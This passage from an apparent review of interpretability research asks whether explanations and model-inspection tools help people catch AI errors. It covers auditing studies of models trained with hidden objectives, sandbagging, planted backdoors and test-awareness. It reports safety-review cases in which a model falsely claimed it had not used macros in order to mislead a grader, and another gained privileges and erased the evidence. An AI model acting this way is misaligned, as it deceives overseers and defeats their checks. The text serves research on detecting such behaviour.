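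The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. The researchers dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction, so no earlier guess could act as an anchor. Half the participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people who didn't, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

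This result is consistent with information overload but doesn't prove it, because nobody measured what participants paid attention to. The formula may also have made the price seem justified. Someone who sees that the model adds $350,000 for each of three bathrooms has a reason to accept a high price, but might look again at the apartment if shown only the total of $1.5 million. A warning could counter that effect too. Under either explanation, it makes sense for a program to flag unusual inputs, as the researchers suggest. They also suggest hiding the coefficients until the user asks for them.

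### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

Members of the public pricing apartments for a small fee may not read a model as carefully as people who build models for a living. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset from the 1994 US census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six of them worked with a generalized additive model, or GAM, which has the form

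prediction = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(hours worked) + ...

Each *f* can be a curve instead of a straight line, and the reader can look at the curves one at a time. The other five had a black box and plots from SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

The researchers had planted problems for the data scientists to find. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as some analysts do when a value is missing. This made the model's predictions spike at 38. Only four of the 11 raised doubts about the spike. One GAM user noticed that 38 had the strongest positive influence and did not know why, but still decided that it "makes sense". Only one person questioned three job categories that all meant federal employee. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today.

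On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. The data scientists rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody worked without plots, so people might have found even fewer problems without them.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these scrambled displays had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as people who saw the real ones. Overall, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy.

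Many respondents had misread the plots. For each type of plot, no more than 5.6% accurately described what the score axis showed, and about half did not understand it at all. Some thought the scores were the model's predictions. People with more experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

Confidence is therefore some evidence of understanding, but a poor substitute for a test of it. In the survey, people who felt that they understood the plots tended to read them better. But *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which tested five kinds of explanation, reports that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them work out a model's outputs. A bank could test its staff's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its decisions on ten applications. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that they could spot the model's mistakes,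 since the people who were best at predicting the apartment model were poor at correcting it.

### Newer experiments

Recent work supports the finding that a readable model does not make people much more likely to take its advice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict how many bikes a rental service would rent out in a given hour. Among those who had to choose whether to use the predictions of a generalized additive model (GAM), 63.9% of people who saw its curves used them, against 60.2% of people who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Being able to adjust the predictions mattered more. When people could change each one by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not change them.

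People who saw the curves had a slightly smaller average error (109 bikes against 116), but this difference was not statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would need nearly 1,300 people to detect an effect of this size reliably, so seeing the curves may still help a little.

An experiment by some of the same researchers gives more reason to hope that people can correct a readable model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on too little of the same bicycle data, so its curves contained implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. The 42 participants' final average error was 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model. Asked to pick which of six ranges of a feature contained a large model error, they were right about 33% of the time, roughly twice the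 rate of guessing.

However, the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants that the model was imperfect, let them practise on 16 cases, half of them chosen because the model did badly on them, and showed them the true answer after each. There was also no black-box group for comparison, so the benefit may have come mostly from the practice. A person could also correct some predictions from general knowledge, without looking at any curve, for example by lowering a prediction because few people cycle in a gale.

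*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied models that identify features people can name and then base their answers on those features. A user can intervene by correcting a feature, then see whether the answer changes. Participants intervened more often when the model was inaccurate. They had probably noticed that something was wrong, but intervening more often doesn't show that they corrected the right features.

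### The case for readable models

People who favour readable models can reply that these experiments mostly tested users in the middle of a task, whereas the main benefit may go to someone who examines the model before anyone uses it. The apartment study supports this reply. To find apartments on which their model would fail, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at its coefficients, saw that each bathroom added a lot to the predicted price, and designed a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Their sales data contained no suitable apartment, so a test that used only those sales would have missed the case. The researchers say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

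The data scientists' results also favour readable models over explanations of black boxes. In the survey, people with GAM plots read them more accurately and with less mental effort than people with SHAP plots, and they were more suspicious of the model when the display was scrambled. The GAM was also no less accurate than the black box on the census data (90.7% versus 90.4%).

This is a good reply for developers and auditors, who can spend a day looking for inputs that make a formula fail. It is less convincing for a judge who sees one defendant at a time, which is closer to how the participants priced apartments. A judge knows much more about the case than the participants knew about New York property, and nobody has shown that the apartment results carry over to courts. Still, Rudin's argument that judges need models they can read would be stronger with evidence that reading them helps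 judges catch errors. Even the data scientists, who were asked directly about the suspicious features, missed more than half the problems.

### Reading a small copy of a large model

When a model is too large to read, a developer can build a surrogate and read that instead. IBM's AITEST can test whether this is possible. As Haldar and colleagues describe it, AITEST collects the model's answers on the training data and trains a decision tree to reproduce them, ignoring the true answers. The tree asks a series of questions, such as whether a person is over 40, and each path through it ends in a prediction. AITEST then measures the tree's average and longest paths, and its fidelity:

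fidelity = (test cases on which the tree and the model agree) ÷ (all test cases).

Haldar and colleagues report these figures for three datasets, the first of which is the census data that the data scientists used:

| Dataset | Average decisions per path | Longest path | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 11.4 | 18 | 91.12% |
| Bank Marketing | 11.29 | 18 | 94.25% |
| US executions | 8.07 | 12 | 97.92% |

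A patient person can follow a path of 18 decisions. Reading the whole tree is much harder, because a tree of yes-or-no decisions can have as many as 2,700 paths when the average path is 11.4 decisions long.

The average also counts every path equally, however many cases follow it. In a tree with paths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 questions, the average path has 2.8. But if 90% of cases end after the first question and the rest need four, the average case needs 1.3. A tester therefore can't tell from the figure of 11.4 how much work a typical case would take.

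On the Adult Income data, the tree gives a different answer from the model in about 9% of cases. Such errors may fall mostly on one kind of decision. If a bank's model refuses 9% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 91% and is wrong about every refusal. A tester should therefore ask for separate fidelity figures for refusals and approvals.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) is more favourable to explanations. It compares models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A black box scored 0.917, a readable GAM 0.900, and a predictor built from SHAP's explanations of the black box 0.895. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations can keep its accuracy and lose little of what the readable model would have shown. This counts against Rudin's view,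 but the comparison measures how much predictive information the explanations carry, and people might still misread them.

Rudin's point that a surrogate can give the wrong reason holds even when its fidelity is perfect. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from one postcode, and in the bank's data, all applicants from that postcode rent their homes and all others own theirs. A tree that refuses renters would match the model on every case in the data, and its reader would think the bank was penalising renters. But the model would also refuse a homeowner who later applied from that postcode, for a reason that doesn't appear in the tree.

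The reader can check for this with paired inputs like those AITEST uses to test for discrimination. One pair differs only in whether the applicant rents, and another differs only in the postcode. If the decision changes only in the postcode pair, the reason shown in the tree is wrong.

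## Whether inspecting a large model's internals helps

Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters. A person reading one parameter a second without stopping would need about 2,200 years to get through them. Inspecting a surrogate like AITEST's decision tree instead would not help, because a chatbot can receive any text and write any text in reply, and no tree small enough to read could imitate that.

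The person would also learn very little in those 2,200 years. In the apartment model, $350,000 was the price of a bathroom. A single weight in a large language model has no such meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

### Why one number means so little

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis that a model represents more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them.

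A tiny invented network shows the difficulty. It has two neurons and has to represent three concepts, which it does with these patterns:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Anger | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the first neuron's value is −0.5, the text could be about medicine or angry, and an inspector has to look at the second neuron to tell which. An angry text about medicine produces the sum of the two patterns, (−1, 0), which is the opposite of the pattern for French. An inspector can therefore decode the neurons only if she knows the patterns and few concepts are present at once. A layer of a large model has thousands of neurons, and the inspector is not given a list of patterns. The weights are even harder to interpret because each one passes on the signals of many concepts together.

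### What four tools show a person

Gradient attribution measures how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. The bank model from the example on formal verification, which counts income and debt in units of $10,000, gives a score of max(0, 2 × income − debt) − 1. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, each extra unit of income raises the score by 2 and each extra unit of debt lowers it by 1, so the gradients are 2 and −1. For an applicant with an income of 1 and the same debt, the max step gives 0 and small changes make no difference, so both gradients are zero. An inspector might conclude that income doesn't matter for this applicant, although an income of 4 would get her the loan. For a language model, a program computes gradients for the numbers that represent each word and combines them into one influence score per word, which the inspector sees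 beside that word in the prompt.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list of patterns that the inspector lacks. It is a second network that rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. In a common version, training minimises

‖*h* − Σ *aᵢdᵢ*‖² + *λ* Σ |*aᵢ*|,

where *aᵢ* is the amount of each direction. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. For the tiny network, a good dictionary would contain the three patterns in the table, and it would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into "1 × medicine". The directions come without names, so a person or a language model reads the texts that activate each one most strongly and writes a label. The inspector then sees a few labels beside each word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders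 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, warn that such dictionaries can have unpredictable gaps and that labelling is sometimes difficult.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes the inspected model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in words. The inspector picks a stretch of text and types a question, such as whether the inspected model represents the user as a doctor. Researchers train oracles on cases where they already know what the activations contain, so it is unclear how reliable the answers are when nobody knows.

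Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need those known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the recreated activation close to the original, so useful information has to pass through the words. The usual score is

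1 − (reconstruction error) ÷ (error from always guessing the average activation).

The NLAs for three of Anthropic's models lost 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

Nothing in this training rewards the verbaliser for writing the truth, and it often makes false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring words. They therefore read the explanations for repeated themes. In their models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) reports that longer training by the same basic method made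 explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the problem by adding a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones.

An inspector who uses an oracle or an NLA reads one model's description of another model's activations, so her judgement depends on an automated system that can be wrong, as it does when she relies on a grading model to score a chatbot.

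### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known test with human inspectors is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it expected would earn a high score in training, even when the user wanted something else, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then searched for it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note that three of the four teams found it. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

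This result is encouraging for white-box access, but it doesn't show that the three successful teams succeeded because they looked inside the network. They also had the training data, which contained the cause of the behaviour, and they used ordinary prompting as well as sparse autoencoders. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed.

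Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later removed part of this ambiguity by having AI agents investigate the same model. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than agents using other methods, and some succeeded without access to the training data, so the activations contain usable information about the objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Black-box access was not enough for the auditors to do this. The outputs may not have been enough because a model that hides an ability produces the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

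Games like these are hard to repeat because they need skilled people for days, and someone who has learned the answer cannot search for it again. Recent tests have mostly used AI agents as the auditors, so their results provide some evidence about the tools but no direct evidence about human auditors.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They installed the behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. The auditor, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version, writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran this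 search 16 times on every version with each of 13 sets of tools.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. None of the white-box tools did as well. The black-box tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. With the weaker training against confession, the average success rate on models that had learned their behaviour from documents was 46.9% with the five white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models that had learned from example conversations, it was about 34% with or without the tools. After the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on one type of model and 3.8 on the other. An auditor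 examining a developer's model with a real hidden behaviour would not know in advance which of these cases it resembled.

Inspecting the model's internals helped the auditor find a political bias, but black-box tools helped at least as much. On one version of the model, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. The sparse autoencoder's labels pointed towards regulation and criticism of government. For another behaviour, in which the model treated one group of people differently, no white-box tool helped, but the auditor found it with a black-box tool in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

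These figures compare each tool with chat, but a company that already used the best black-box tool would want to know what a white-box tool would add to it, which is the equivalent of the conditional detection rate, *q*. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor one extra tool at a time, so their averages don't measure that rate. A white-box tool with a low overall success rate could still be worth having if it found behaviours that the black-box tool missed.

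### Pando and the limit on what a tool can add

A tool can look useful only because it prompts the auditor to notice something the model's answers had already revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate this effect from the information the tool itself provides. They trained 720 small models, each with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each input had ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and each model followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of those fields.

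The auditors, again AI agents, saw ten inputs with the model's decisions. Some also saw what one tool produced for those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it thought the model was following, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. These are the results in percent for models with no training to explain their decisions:

| Information beyond the ten examples | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields | Average |
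|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 |
| Gradients | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing, a map of how features affect one another | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 |

The two gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 and 5 points. None of the others gave a reliable gain.

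Zhong and colleagues convincingly explain the difference by examining what determined each tool's scores for the fields. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but less than 3% for sparse autoencoders and the other methods that read the model's representation of the input. These methods could show that the model had represented a car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision.

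Accuracy also understates what the gradient methods achieved. Relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the fields in the rule by nearly 17 points on average, and by about 23 points for rules with four fields. But the auditor often got the thresholds wrong, such as how much horsepower was enough, so its predictions improved much less. For a bank that mainly wants to know whether its model uses postcodes, naming the right fields may matter more than predicting every decision.

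Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2).

Here *I* is the information, measured in nats, that the tool adds about the model's decision for someone who already has the examples, the new input and any explanation the model has given. A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the examples already contain adds zero nats, so it cannot raise accuracy.

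The actual gain can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose an auditor predicts that a model will approve an applicant because she thinks the chance is 60%. A tool then raises her estimate to 70% half the time and lowers it to 50% the other half. This adds about 0.02 nats of information, but she has no reason to change her prediction in either case, so she is still right 60% of the time. If the tool instead moved her estimate to 80% or 40%, she would predict refusal in the second case and be right 70% of the time. That 10-point gain would come from about 0.09 nats, for which the limit is 21 points.

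The limit also assumes that the auditor makes the best use of the examples, and these auditors did not. A simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the AI agent without tools. The program had an advantage because it was written with the knowledge that the rules were trees. Gradients may therefore have helped partly by pointing the agent to facts in the examples. Relevance patching beat the program as well, though, so it probably supplied some new information.

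Better use of the tools improved the results only slightly. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. The best version raised the accuracy of relevance patching by only one or two points, and the agent found no new source of information about the rules.

### Faults that nobody planted

AuditBench and Pando used behaviours that researchers had put into the models. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for odd behaviour that models already had. In their method, CHIVE, an AI agent reads a model's answers to thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, picks out something unexpected, and changes the prompt to find the cause.

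In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code that returns a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the inputs caused the mistake. The programmer had named them "max" and "min", although the code does not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

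Karvonen and colleagues turned experiments like this into a prediction test. An AI agent read the original exchange and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would substantially alter the behaviour. It could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder on the original exchange. There were 1,294 such questions about Gemma. The scores are AUCs for ranking changes that mattered above those that didn't:

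| Predicting agent | Exchange only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and two of the tools made Gemini perform clearly worse. The result was the same with a second, smaller target model. The finding is more credible because all four researchers had helped build at least one of the tools they were testing.

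The tools did affect the predictions. NLA explanations often mentioned both the part of the prompt that the experiment changed and the behaviour itself, but they identified the first as a cause of the second for only three of the 479 changes that altered the behaviour. When an explanation didn't state this link, the agent tended to decide that the change would make no difference. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 became better at recognising changes that didn't matter (81% right, up from 74%) and worse at recognising those that did (63%, down from 73%).

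In one case, a plausible explanation misled the agent. Gemma had to choose a channel on a streaming site and picked one belonging to a famous streamer. The NLA explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the agent that read them concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The agent without the NLA noticed the name there and predicted correctly.

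Anyone who can run the model can also answer these questions directly by changing the prompt, collecting 30 new answers and counting the results. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, and put the cost of a complete investigation by Claude Opus at about one or two dollars. For causes that lie in the prompt, their result supports Shen's view that being able to run a model matters more than being able to see inside it.

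They chose such questions because the answers can be checked. They argue that if a tool fails on these questions, it deserves less trust on questions people can't check, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a tool might reveal what a model has recognised and still be useless for predicting how it would act on a different prompt.

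Bazzani and Mossing found some support for that distinction. They tested whether NLAs could reveal facts about a text, such as the writer's native language, that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, didn't report well when asked. The texts were essays, book extracts and blog posts. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text itself. But improving the NLA brought no clear progress in determining whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer, possibly because activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

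### Are these tests fair to the tools?

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has a secret word and its activations refer to that word during a conversation about gardening, the inspector has a strong clue. A natural fault like Gemma's gives no such clue, because names like "max" and "min" belong in a conversation about code.

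But planting a behaviour can also damage the model and hide what a tool would otherwise show. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models. These scored 85.7% as well as the model they came from on one test of conversation, and 46.7% as well on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues used a gentler method to retrain them with the same hidden rules, then tried the logit lens, which translates activations partway through a network into the output words they favour. The tool's results tended to improve most where retraining had restored the most general ability. Some of Pando's negative results may therefore be due to damage to the models, although the evidence is a correlation and covers only one tool.

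The targets were also small. The largest had 70 billion parameters and Pando's had 2 billion, so the tools may not work equally well on the biggest models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did better than those for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests, but they caution that the comparison is hard to interpret. There may also be less for a tool to reveal in a stronger model. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Claude Opus 4.8 about the same texts, it was much more accurate than Qwen without any help from activations.

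A further objection is that CHIVE allowed the agents only to read activations, while a person investigating a real model could also alter them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet in which Opus 4.6 was going to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The NLA explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the explanation to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activation, and had the model continue. About half the time, the model switched to the new ending, usually "mouse" or "house". This is much better evidence than the explanation alone. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid such experiments because they come close to running the changed prompt. AuditBench did include tools that alter activations, with mixed results. One tool meant to make the models more honest cut the auditor's success to 22.3%, partly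 because the altered models reported faults they did not have.

AI agents may also use the tools badly, and a person might do better. In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder once gave the auditor labels about the input and output formats of programming problems, which bore directly on the hidden behaviour. The auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A programmer might have made the connection. This objection is weaker against CHIVE, where three much stronger agents failed to benefit and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better instructions and settings made no difference. Even so, a useful test of human inspectors would give some of them internal tools and others only good black-box tools, and would cover many models, whereas Marks and colleagues had only four teams and one model.

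All these tests may be easier for inspectors than facing a determined opponent would be. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in certain kinds of model a dishonest trainer could plant faults that no practical inspection can reveal.

### What internals have changed in safety reviews

Anthropic has used these tools on its models before release and described some of the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give details of several cases from 2026.

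While reviewing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored its tools' results. In one test, researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. Someone who read only the record of the test might reasonably have suspected deception. NLA explanations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before it used the calculator. The explanations referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of features indicated that the model's earlier answer had outweighed the calculator's.

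This is their clearest case of internals changing a safety judgement, and the new judgement was more reassuring. However, an NLA reads one layer and loses part of the information in it, so finding no earlier reference to deception is weak evidence that there was no plan.

In another case, the tools helped researchers find a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer, and in one example before any plausible clue appeared in the prompt. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. An inspector can accept this conclusion without trusting the NLA, because anyone with access can read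 the faulty data.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the NLA was necessary for the guess. They described this behaviour and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes. For every behaviour, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. An investigator could therefore have asked a chatbot for ideas and then checked the data. But their descriptions left out irrelevant details, which made guessing easier than it would have been for the original investigators.

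Other cases concern a model's motive. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false statement, but the explanations added evidence that it was deliberate, which matters when a company has to decide whether a model is careless or dishonest. Bazzani and Mossing describe a similar case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview gained computer privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

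Inspecting a model's internals may help most when the model passes a safety test because it has recognised the test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the test is whether it resorts to blackmail. Opus 4.6 did not, and the written record, including its reasoning, contained no sign that it had recognised a test. However, an NLA explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model had recognised the test, its pass is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

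Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's signals changed when they should. They took 50 random words from each of the model's transcripts and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if the NLA's explanation of any of those words referred to a test. Such references were more common in tests than in ordinary use, where 2 of 50 coding sessions counted as showing suspicion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The references became less frequent when the researchers made the test scenarios more realistic. A developer could use the same measurement to find the scenarios that a model recognises as tests, rewrite them and run the safety test again.

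## Whether explanations and AI reviewers improve the human check

Few people who check a model's outputs can examine its activations. They are more likely to get a heatmap, a short written explanation or a second model's opinion alongside the output. This help can make reviewers more confident without making them better at finding errors. To test whether it improves detection, an experiment has to compare *q*, here the share of the machine's errors that people catch, with and without the help.

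### Heatmaps and random weights

The saliency maps that Rudin criticised are also called heatmaps. If a heatmap highlights a crack in a metal part, an inspector may conclude that the model found the crack. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of whether a heatmap can support that conclusion. They made a heatmap for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output end. They made a new heatmap at each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that reflects what the model learned should change a great deal.

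When the network's weights were randomized, heatmaps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the patterns detected in a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the answer back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. Most people would expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline, so a person would probably have found these heatmaps convincing.

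After the network's top layers were randomized, a method called integrated gradients gave the pixels signed importance scores that had almost no relation to the original ones. But the bird's shape remained visible in the picture of those scores even after several more blocks were randomized. Someone who only looked at the picture might not have noticed that much of the network had been randomized.

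*Sanity Checks* used ordinary photographs, where a method that only traces the main object often seems right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed this version of the test. A method that fails on one task may therefore be useful on another, so a company has to test it on its own task.

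Passing the 2018 test isn't enough either, because it requires only that heatmaps depend on the network's weights. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four kinds of network to sort maps of semiconductor wafers by their pattern of defects. Grad-CAM, which passes the test, highlighted nearly the same area in the upper-left corner of every wafer for one network, whatever the defect, and favoured a different region for another. Both networks classified the wafers well, but their heatmaps barely depended on the wafer.

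Jia and colleagues also erased pixels in the order in which each heatmap ranked them, and tracked the probability the model gave to its original answer. The score is the area under that curve:

deletion score = ∫₀¹ *P*(original answer | top share *f* of pixels erased) d*f*.

Lower scores are better. If the probability falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the first 20% of pixels are removed, the score is 0.1. If it reaches 0 only when all the pixels are gone, the score is 0.5. Grad-CAM scored between 0.43 and 0.53 on three of the four networks, while RISE scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four. RISE covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and records how the model's answer changes, so it needs only black-box access.

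These scores came from erasing pixels by setting them to zero, and the method of erasing mattered a great deal. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, the score of the best built-in heatmap went from 0.22 to 0.69, and it fell behind Grad-CAM on two of the networks. Blurring fills a spot with its surroundings, which may leave part of a defect visible. On photographs of manufactured goods, RISE did worse than the built-in method for three of the four networks. A factory therefore can't assume that a heatmap's good score in another setting applies to its own.

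None of these experiments measured whether inspectors caught more faults. They show only which heatmaps could give an inspector true information.

### A false cue that nobody mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested people in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The team trained some image models to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital's tag that appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm the fault, they added the cue to other images and counted how often the model switched to the answer associated with it. A model counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

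Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues. These are the median ratings:

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
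| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no explanation was effective for people without a warning, because none led them to reject the faulty models conclusively. Heatmaps and concept scores did each lower the median rating of the faulty model to 3, a point below the sound one, so people had apparently noticed something. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that got a 3 from its reviewer might well go ahead with the model. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rated the faulty model below 3, and a program can score a concept only after somebody has named it.

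Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. In the X-ray experiments, they often highlighted the tag even for a sound model that ignored it, so a careful reader might have rejected a good model.

Anyone who suspects the tag can confirm or rule it out without a heatmap by pasting the tag onto other X-rays, as the researchers did. A heatmap is most useful if it raises that suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view of whether some explanations can do this, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation could reveal an unknown cue.

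### Explanations that argue for the answer

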